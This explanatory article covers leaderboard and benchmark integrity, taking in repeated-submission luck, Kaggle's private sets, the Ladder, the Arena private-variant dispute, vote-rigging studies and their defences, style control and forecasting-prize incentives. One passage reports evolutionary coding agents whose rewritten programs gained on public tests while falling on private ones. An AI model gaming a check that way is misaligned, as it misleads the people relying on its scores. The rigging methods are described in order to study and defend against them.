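If the entries differ in quality, choosing the highest score also tends to find a better system. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The best published rating will be about 46 points above the average version. The share of that gain due to measurement error equals the error's share of the total variance, 11²/(11² + 20²), or 23%. About 11 of the 46 points are luck, and the other 35 are a real improvement.

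### Private test sets and final choices

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that Kaggle's public board shows each contestant's highest public score, so each result is the best of however many submissions they made. The private test set corrects for this at the deadline, because contestants never saw their scores on it. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit, which reduces the advantage of repeated attempts.

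Before the deadline, contestants choose which entries will count, usually two. If all their entries counted, repeated submissions would give them an advantage on the private set, as they do on the public one. With two final choices, the average gain from chance is at most about 0.56 standard errors.

DrivenData, another competition host, does count every submission. A contestant called kuddai asked on its forum which one decides the final ranking and was told it was the one with the highest private score. Other users objected that this rewards making more submissions. One pointed out that a contestant could submit the same model with different cut-offs, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and be ranked on whichever one happened to suit the private data.

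The objection is sound, although the size of the effect depends on how different the submissions are. On a private set of 1,000 questions, the best of 100 independent entries, each with a true score of 70%, would score about 73.6% on average. If the entries were variations on one model, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the best would score about 71.1%, which is still a useful advantage in a close contest.

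DrivenData's rule does spare contestants from choosing badly. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one Kaggle entrant's full record. The entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 on the public set, while their best public scores were 0.852 to 0.856. A model that other contestants had shared scored 0.856 in public and 0.832 in private. The entrant concluded that choosing by public score had lost them a medal-class result. But the 0.860 is the highest of many private scores, so it is probably partly luck, and the same model might not have come out best on a fresh test.

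Splitting the data into public and hidden tasks works poorly when both sets are tiny. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents in which several entries shared the top public planning score of 72.73. Three of them fell by 18 points on the hidden tasks, while an entry that scored 45.45 on the public tasks rose to 63.64. The paper attributes the falls to prompts that suppressed the specific errors seen on the public tasks. That may be right, but the scores move in steps of one-eleventh, so 18 points is only two tasks out of 11, and chance alone often produces a gap that large.

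A private test set also becomes less reliable if contests keep reusing it. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting (recounted in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, 2026). In the worst case, where entries are independent and each can solve half of such tasks, the best of 10,000 would score about 69% by chance. Real entries are not independent, so the true inflation was probably much smaller, but nobody can measure it without new tasks.

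### The Ladder

The private test set protects the final order but leaves the public board open to exploitation. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no skill. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. The attacker then submits the majority answer among the kept sets for each question. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 public questions, the final entry would score about 61% in public but 50% on new questions.

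Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimals, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only for a clear improvement. It uses error rates, so lower is better, and a step size η:

1. Calculate the new submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If it is lower than the contestant's published score by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
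3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

The first submission always gets a score. Suppose η is 0.01 and the published error rate is 0.20. A submission with an error rate of 0.195 leaves the published rate at 0.20, and one with 0.187 changes it to 0.19. The contestant never learns that the 0.195 submission was slightly better, so an attacker can't collect small lucky gains.

The Ladder doesn't try to score every submission accurately. It only tries to keep the published score close to the lowest true error rate the contestant has achieved so far. With n test questions, k submissions and a suitable η, Blum and Hardt prove that the gap is very likely to stay below a constant times

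(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The proof depends on how little the contestant learns. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can fall only about 1/η times, and a short list of when it fell, and to what value, describes all the feedback. Few such lists are possible, so the feedback can lead the contestant to only a limited number of different submissions. A reasonably large test set will measure all of them accurately at once.

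The guarantee covers the worst case and is loose. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the formula in the proof shows only that the published score is within about 22 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. But a million submissions would widen that margin only to about 26 points. With ordinary published scores, the error that the attack can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 1,000 times as many submissions would make it about 32 times as large, until the score reached its limit.

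Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k/n), even if the contestant fixes every submission in advance. The bonus for the best of k equally good entries grows at the same rate. A leaderboard that publishes the best score from one test set can't avoid this error, whatever feedback rule it uses.

Organisers may find it hard to choose η before a contest, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them on the same questions. In a simulated attack on 4,000 questions, this version's error was no larger than chance would produce for that many random entries, while Kaggle's method reported a heavily inflated score. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality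 contest. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and none of the differences between the two boards was statistically significant.

Honest contestants get less feedback from the Ladder. If two submissions are scored on 300 public images, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A contestant who improves by one point would usually see no change. The method also assumes each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as much data. For this case, Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that runs one Ladder for each place on the board.

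### How much overfitting happens in practice

Blum and Hardt suggest that many contestants already behave as if they were using the Ladder. Contestants ignore the small fluctuations that lead to overfitting if they check the board only to see whether a new system clearly beats their old one. If most do this, public scores should be fairly accurate even without special protection.

Roelofs and colleagues tested how accurate public leaderboard scores are, using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Contestants could overfit the public set but got no feedback from the private set, so a drop from the public to the private score suggests overfitting. The researchers compared the two scores for all submissions, then for the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be worst. For contests scored by accuracy, they also calculated how often chance alone would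 produce such gaps.

Roelofs and colleagues found little or no overfitting in most contests. The evidence was more mixed for the best submissions, but the effects were usually below one percentage point of accuracy. The contests with large gaps between public and private scores mostly had other problems. In one, on decoding brain activity, the test data came from seven people and the organisers had not divided it at random. Another had only 400 public and 100 private reviews. They concluded that differences between the data sets may be a bigger problem than repeated use of one of them.

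These results show that repeated submissions rarely make a bad system look good. They are weaker evidence about the order at the top, because the study compared scores, not ranks, and small changes in score can reorder systems that are close together.

Researchers built new test sets for well-known image-recognition benchmarks outside Kaggle that developers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same (*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026)). *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to something other than overfitting, because improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones.

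AI agents may change this, because they can try far more versions than a person can. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) studied four frameworks that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. The study used private tests to rescore the results of 30 runs on problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems: the public score rose while the private score fell. On one problem, one framework gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and another lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. With only seven or eight problems per framework, 30% is two or three problems, so the study shows that agents can overfit badly but not how often they do.

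### Private variants on Arena

A voting board has no private test set, so the votes that show a developer which version is best can also produce that version's published rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, argues that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage on Arena.

To find unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 variants on the main board to Meta, all before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 to Google and seven to Amazon. They found 16 more Meta variants on the board for images, and none from academic labs. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts are approximate. Companies could withdraw any variant and publish only the best one.

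LMArena rejected the charge that this was an unstated policy, citing rules from March 2024 in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) did let companies test an unreleased model anonymously until its rating stabilised or they withdrew it, but the steps covered one model at a time. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company could test several variants.

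LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Cohere's tests don't show whether smaller developers knew about the option. Singh and colleagues say they learned of it only after asking LMArena why users rarely saw Cohere's models.

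### How many points the variants were worth

Estimates of the gain from testing many variants differ widely. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

Most of the difference comes from what each simulated. LMArena assumed identical variants, so its 11 points are due entirely to chance. Singh and colleagues' formula for identical variants gives 17.7 points in the same case, but it uses an approximation that is too high for 50 entries, where the exact value is about 14.

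The 50-point gain comes from variants whose true ratings differ, and their published scores have a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. By the earlier formula, luck would account for only about 8 of the 50 points if each variant received 1,000 votes, and about 3 if each received 3,000. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes the effect of choosing a better model with random error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The note also says that the size of the gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose.

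LMArena is right that most of the 50 points would be a real difference in how much Arena's voters like the models. But a company that can test 20 variants on those voters has an advantage over one that has to guess which version they will prefer. More votes don't remove that advantage, and the chosen variant may not be better for anything else.

Singh and colleagues also ran two experiments on Arena itself. In the first, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied with slightly different figures, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 (+18/−22), and said that the scores are within normal noise because the intervals overlap. That is correct, since the gap on LMArena's figures is about 0.9 standard errors, and two identical models would differ by at least that much nearly 40% of the time. But this doesn't address the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher of two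 such scores gains about six points on average from noise alone.

In the second experiment, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's own tests scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the versions probably did differ, but one pair gives a poor estimate of how much variants usually differ.

### Sampling rates and access to data

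Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues calculated that the highest daily share of battles was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances by GPT-4.5 in 100 battles on one day, so it has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Taking the highest of many noisy daily shares also inflates the figures, especially for companies with many models. Even so, the tenfold gap between Reka and the two largest companies' shares is far too large to be noise.

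LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. More appearances don't raise a model's expected rating, but they narrow its margin of error and give its developer more user requests.

The dispute over data shares was smaller than it first seemed. LMArena said that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8% because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and that the correct share was 40.9%. The revised paper gives 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models, a total of 38.6%. OpenAI had about 20.4% and Google 19.2%.

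To test how useful Arena data was, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. They used a language model to judge each version against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
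| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while the score on the knowledge test MMLU did not improve. LMArena reasonably objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. The experiment shows that training on Arena's requests helps with similar requests, and some requests recur. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

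Arena also removed models unevenly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, the ranking changed order when one was retired while the mix of requests was shifting, because the retired model's old results no longer matched current use. LMArena agreed to mark retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

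### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena still allows testing of private variants. It had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by the time it had evaluated 400 public ones (LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*). Arena argues on its help page that AI companies test many variations anyway, and that it opens this process to the public.

Arena's policy, as of October 2026, allows a developer to test several variants under separate anonymous labels, subject to Arena's capacity. Each test runs until the rating stabilises or the developer withdraws the model. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model. Developers can no longer withdraw a model once public testing begins, and scores from before release stay preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

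Arena has also tightened its rules for matching scores to released models. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on Arena, but the version tested differed from the one the public could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the public version to the leaderboard. If a model joins the leaderboard through early access on Arena, its developer must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned release. Arena removes the model if this is false.

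The sampling rule has also changed, though less noticeably. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, gave every public model a roughly equal chance of selection, with exceptions such as more battles for new or leading models. The October copy keeps the equal chance and allows adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience, but no longer mentions new or leading models.

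### Which remedies work

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would show readers how many variants a company tested and their lower average, but it wouldn't lower the top score or change the ranking. If Meta's 27 variants were all equally good, the highest score would still be about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each. Companies might also stop testing early versions in public if every weak one stayed on the leaderboard.

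Limiting the number of variants a company can test directly reduces the advantage it gets from luck. With three variants, the expected bonus at 1,000 votes falls from 22 points to about 9. The limit has to cover the whole period before a release, because a company could otherwise test three variants a week for nine weeks.

The best remedy is to retest the chosen variant on new samples, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to new votes. The company still keeps any real improvement it found. But the board has to drop the votes that decided the choice. If it adds 1,000 new votes to the original 1,000, the 22-point bonus only falls to 11 points, and after 9,000 new votes it is still about 2 points. Dropping the original votes then would widen the margin of error only from ±6.8 to ±7.2 points, so there is little reason to keep them.

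Arena's policy requires fresh votes but doesn't say whether earlier votes still count towards the rating. The 2025 reply proposed a weaker rule that would label a score provisional until 2,000 more votes arrived, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A company that tested exactly 10 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each would have kept an advantage of about 12 points with no provisional label.

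Retesting also fails if the developer can withdraw after seeing the new result and try again with another variant. Arena's rule against stopping a public test prevents this, as long as every public test results in a listed score.

The third remedy is to subtract the expected bonus from the score. This requires knowing the number of attempts, the correlation between them and the spread of their true scores. With 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, luck contributes about 11 points, so subtracting the full 22 would rank the model too low. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for choosing the best result in randomised experiments, finds no method that is best for every purpose and warns that some are too conservative.

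A leaderboard that publishes every variant has the data to estimate the spread of their scores, which makes a correction for repeated submissions much more accurate. Without that data, the organiser depends on developers to report their failed attempts honestly.

Corrections are more useful for the luck that comes from ranking models, which exists even when every developer submits once. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this luck by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the test tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how much each place on the board gains from noise. The organiser can do this without knowing about private attempts. It is also one of the few options when a benchmark has no new questions, since retesting the winner on the same tasks would repeat much of the same luck.

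## Protecting vote-based rankings from manipulation

New votes correct a ranking inflated by early luck only if the new voters judge the replies on their merits. Some people may vote to help a particular company, and honest voters may prefer a long or neatly formatted reply to a more accurate one. Either can change the order, because adjacent models near the top of a vote-based leaderboard are often only a few dozen votes apart.

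### How few votes decide first place

If a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents, one more win or loss moves its rating by about 347/n points. In a November 2026 reading, Arena's leader had 4,273 votes and a 4-point lead, so about 50 extra losses would have dropped it out of first place. The runner-up, with 20,779 votes, would have needed about 240 extra wins to draw level.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal changes the leader. Because there are too many possible sets of votes to test them all, their software estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings. Refitting confirms every change they report, but the search may miss a smaller set.

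In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing just two moves GPT-4-0125-preview above GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4-0125-preview.

| Data | Judges | Votes or matches | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
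| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI leaderboards. Its 80 questions were written to separate strong models from weak ones, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues attribute its robustness to the questions and the expert judges. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also more robust than the other leaderboards when a language model did the judging.

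The gaps between models probably matter more. MT-bench compares only six models, so its top scores are less likely to be close together. When the researchers deleted every Chatbot Arena match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two. Deleting the matches of the second to fifth models raised the number to 63.

Expressing the removed votes as a percentage also makes large boards look worse. Suppose two models have n votes each against evenly matched opponents, and the gap between them is barely statistically significant. Removing about 2.8√n of the leader's wins would erase the gap, which is about 9% of the leader's votes if n is 1,000 but under 1% if n is 100,000. A small percentage is therefore normal on a large board, but two votes out of 57,477 is far fewer than it would take to erase any significant lead.

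Those two votes show that the top models were nearly tied, which a confidence interval would also show. Removing a random 1% of the votes changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in none on any of the other boards.

Shared ranks offer limited protection. Under Arena's old rule, which let models with overlapping intervals share first place, removing 29 votes changed which models held first place. On Search Arena, changing the result took only 25 removals with shared ranks, compared with 61 under the plain order, because a tiny shift can make two intervals start to overlap.

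### Deliberate vote rigging

Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, so someone who wants to help one model must first work out which reply it wrote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions showed that simple software can recognise a chosen model's replies more than 95% of the time. They then simulated dishonest voting offline, using about 1.7 million past votes.

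Moving one of the top five models up or down by one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. The hardest model to push down already had 77,509 votes. Models near the bottom, which had far fewer votes, took only about 30% as many dishonest votes to move on average. But an attacker has to wait for the chosen model to appear, so the one-place moves among the top five took 10,000 to 196,000 conversations.

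Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a chosen model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a match. A model's rank depends on its rivals' ratings as well as its own, so it can gain a place when a rival just above it loses to a third model. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 dishonest votes, voting only when the chosen model appeared raised it by about four places on average, while voting in every match raised it by about ten.

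Those gains assume that the attacker always knows which models are replying. When the attacker could not identify half the models, the gain for one mid-table model fell to four to six places. In a smaller and more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes, the average gain was three to five places. Most of these tests concern models in the middle of the board, where a few points can move a model several places, so they are weaker evidence about manipulation of first place.

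The Google and Berkeley researchers compare defences by what they add to the attacker's bill:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of learning to recognise the model.

Without defences, the estimated cost of an attack is about $440, nearly all of it for the recognition software. Requiring a login raises the price of each account, and limiting votes per account raises the number of accounts needed. If the board ignores prompts it has already seen, the attacker also has to prepare a new prompt each time, at about $2.20 each. At that price, the one-place moves that took 10,000 to 196,000 conversations would cost roughly $22,000 to $430,000.

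This defence is much weaker against a developer promoting its own model, because developers can recognise their own model's writing far more easily than outsiders can and have the most to gain from a higher rank. Logins can also drive away honest voters or change how they behave.

Another defence is to look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. The simulated test flagged users whose votes would be very unlikely from an honest voter, at a 1% significance level, which means it would also flag about 1 in 100 honest users. Attackers who follow the public ranking in matches that don't matter to their goal are much harder to spot. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered ratings so that anyone who copies them stands out, but enough noise to catch attackers also scrambles the public ranking.

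Min and colleagues tested some simpler rules. Suspending users who give the same answer many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy. Discarding any vote for a model that the existing ratings gave less than a 30% chance of winning cut the best strategies' gain from about ten places to six or seven.

I would not recommend that last rule, because it also discards honest upsets. A model that truly wins 25% of its votes against a stronger rival would lose credit for those wins, while its losses would still count. This would make errors in the existing ranking harder to correct. The rule would probably have discarded the two votes that decided first place in the study by Huang and colleagues, although nothing suggests the voters were dishonest.

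Arena's developers worked with the Google and Berkeley team on these defences. When the study appeared in January 2025, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the board.

### Bias in honest votes

Honest votes can also produce a misleading ranking, which filters for cheating won't catch. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival voting board that admits only verified users, with one account each. On that board, a reply 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other reply won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Longer replies may contain more useful material, so these figures don't show how much of the preference is a mistake.

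Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that LMSYS published in August 2024, add style to the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γz))),

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, γ is the effect of length, and

z = (length of A's reply − length of B's reply) / (sum of the two lengths).

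Dividing by the sum makes the length difference relative. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Because reply lengths vary from vote to vote, even between the same two models, the software can estimate γ separately from the models' strengths.

Suppose A wins 55% of its votes against B, a lead of 35 rating points, but A's replies are always three times as long as B's. Then z is 0.5. If γ, estimated from the rest of the data, is also 0.5, length accounts for more than A's whole lead, and B is about 9 points ahead after adjusting for length.

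The full version includes terms for headings, bold text and lists as well as length, which had by far the largest effect. With these terms, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, adds emojis and tone to the features covered by style control. A language model labelled the tone of each reply from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while emojis had almost no effect once the formula included the other features. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised for human preference, both dropped in the ranking with these additions. Developers can tune a model's style to please voters without using dishonest votes, and style control reduces the reward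 for that tuning.

Scale AI includes loading time in its ranking formula. It found that voters preferred slower replies, and suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. With all of Scale AI's style terms in the formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

A style term can take away credit that a model deserves. A worked explanation makes an answer to a maths problem longer and often better, and the formula can't separate the useful length from the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials as a remedy. The effect of style also depends on the task, which is why Arena returned its search board to the ordinary formula in August 2025. The uncorrected ranking is more useful for finding out which model people enjoy using. The corrected one is closer to a ranking of content, but it doesn't measure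 accuracy.

### Arena's filters and corrections

Arena records changes to its method in a public changelog. The table lists the main measures against distorted votes.

| Measure | Date | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on repeated prompts | July 2025, extended to image and video boards in January 2026 | Many votes on the same text | The same intent expressed in different words |
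| Identity-leak filter | Strengthened in July 2025, applied more consistently from January 2026 | Conversations that ask a model for its name | Voters who recognise a model by its writing |
| Anomalous-voter filter | September 2025 | Users whose choices look arbitrary | People who vote rarely or mostly agree with others |
| Terms for position and shared organisation | May 2026 | The average advantage from each | Effects that differ between models or voters |

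To limit repeated prompts, Arena keeps only some of the votes on each of the most frequent 0.5%. This removed about 10% of all votes. The rule mainly keeps a few common requests from dominating the ratings, since a popular question isn't evidence of cheating. The identity-leak filter affected fewer than 4% of votes. It blocks the easiest way to rig the rankings, but the recognition software in the 2025 studies could identify models that didn't give their names.

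The anomalous-voter filter is harder to judge, because Arena's entry gives neither a threshold nor the number of votes removed. Its success depends on how much each person votes. On Scale AI's board, about 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, which is too few to tell a dishonest voter from an honest one whose votes look unusual by chance. The filter could also remove people with unusual but sincere tastes, which would make the board reflect majority taste even more strongly.

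Arena said that the January 2026 changes altered the rankings only slightly, though boards with few votes could move more. This suggests that the errors the filters can detect had little effect on most rankings, but it is weak evidence about the effect of careful rigging, which would pass through both the old and new filters.

For its video leaderboards, Arena used to let members of a public Discord channel vote on videos that other people had requested. It revealed the models' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before then. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

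The May 2026 terms correct the votes that Arena collects by turning some direct chats into contests. Like the style terms, each is a single number. One measures the advantage of the left-hand model in these contests, and the other measures the advantage of a model from the same company as the earlier replies. If Arena assigns the sides at random, the position effect mostly evens out over many votes, although it adds noise. The company effect doesn't even out because visitors choose the model they chat with, so popular companies' models would more often follow a reply from the same company and gain the advantage. Arena applies both terms on its text, vision, search and document boards.

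### Reweighting and sampling

One complaint about Arena, as Willison summarised it, is that a model that stays in it longer has more chances to rise. Extra matches alone don't raise the expected rating, but they can distort it if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong about some pairs.

Suppose X and Y are equally strong, and M wins 60% of 9,000 votes against X but only 40% of 1,000 votes against Y. Overall, M wins 58%, which puts it 56 points above both. If M had faced X and Y equally often, it would have won half its votes and tied with them.

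Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models meets, which would give X and Y equal influence on M's rating. The rating would be less precise, because M's 10,000 votes would be equivalent to only about 3,600 split evenly between X and Y. Its margin would grow from about ±7 points to ±11.

Sampling models evenly avoids that loss, so balancing the matches while collecting votes is better than correcting the imbalance later. Arena samples public models roughly evenly. Every battle there includes at least one public model, so two unreleased variants never meet, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. Scale AI favours pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. But one side of each comparison is the model the user has already chosen to chat with, so the most popular models still appear more often.

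Arena says that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets. This is true of the mix of opponents, but less certain when the kinds of request change over time, because the rating of a model sampled heavily in one month will depend more on that month's requests. Reweighting also does not address the extra user data that, as Singh and colleagues pointed out, developers get from heavily sampled models.

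## Designing prizes that reward accurate forecasts

Forecasting tournaments have no voters to manipulate, but their prizes can give entrants a reason to submit probabilities they don't believe. The scoring rule is usually not at fault. The Brier score, for example, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, and statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. If S(q, x) is the score for reporting q when the outcome is x, and higher scores are better, then for every belief p and every other report q,

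p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) > p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0).

Some natural scoring rules fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.72 by honestly saying 17%, but 0.80 by saying 5%.

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the reward is proportional to it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, points out that a weather forecaster's bonus should therefore rise steadily with the score instead of starting at some threshold, as a prize for first place does.

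### Exaggerating to win

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event is 60% likely, and the best score wins the only prize. If they all say 60%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them says 100% while the others say 60%, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens. Their chance of winning rises to 60%, even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

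Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize by predicting an event that they all believe has a 60% chance of happening, with ties broken at random. They can improve their chances of winning by exaggerating, until six say 100% and four say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of the prize and would lower it by switching sides, while anyone who still says 60% can't win. The average forecast is still 60%, but no individual forecast is useful, and the winner is someone who happened to pick the right side.

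Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that two forecasters who care about both their score and beating the other should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. They also showed how someone who knows about the competition can correct the reported probabilities.

Forecasters with different beliefs have the same incentive to misreport them. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

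Exaggerated forecasts can help a sponsor who only wants a good average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under one common model, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Forecasters all rely on the public information they share, and exaggeration gives more weight to what each of them knows privately. Witkowski and colleagues add that better ways of combining forecasts are more accurate than the simple average and can use honest reports. Leaderboards, by contrast, are used to judge individual forecasters.

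### Hedging to protect a lead

A forecaster who is well ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose one forecaster knows which outcome of each of 50 events has a 70% chance, while all the rivals say 50% every time. If the informed forecaster honestly says 70%, they win outright when the less likely outcome happens in fewer than 20 events, which has a probability of about 92%. If they say 60%, they win with up to 22 such events, which raises their chance to about 99%. Their expected Brier score is slightly worse, but they are far enough ahead that a steadier score matters more.

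Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this problem can persist in long tournaments, contrary to what many people assumed. In a setting like this one, the informed forecaster does better by hedging than by being roughly honest, however many events there are. But the gain shrinks as events are added, and with 200 events the honest forecaster in the example already wins more than 99% of the time. The paper also shows that two rivals will stay close to the truth if both think they could win and neither is sure what the other will report.

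MacKay admits that he hedged while leading a World Cup forecasting tournament in his mathematics department at York. With a few matches left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, so that the runner-up could not catch him. His submissions almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up turned out to have been submitting throughout. MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts before the first event. That stops entrants from reacting to the standings, but it doesn't stop exaggeration, since the ten forecasters in the earlier example exaggerate even though they all report at the same time.

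### Why the best forecaster often loses

The best forecaster can also lose by chance when everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities were spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each entrant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, from 0 for the best entrant to 30 percentage points for the worst, and were randomly too high or too low on each question.

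In one-on-one comparisons, an entrant who was typically off by 10 points beat one who was off by 15 about 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best almost never won.

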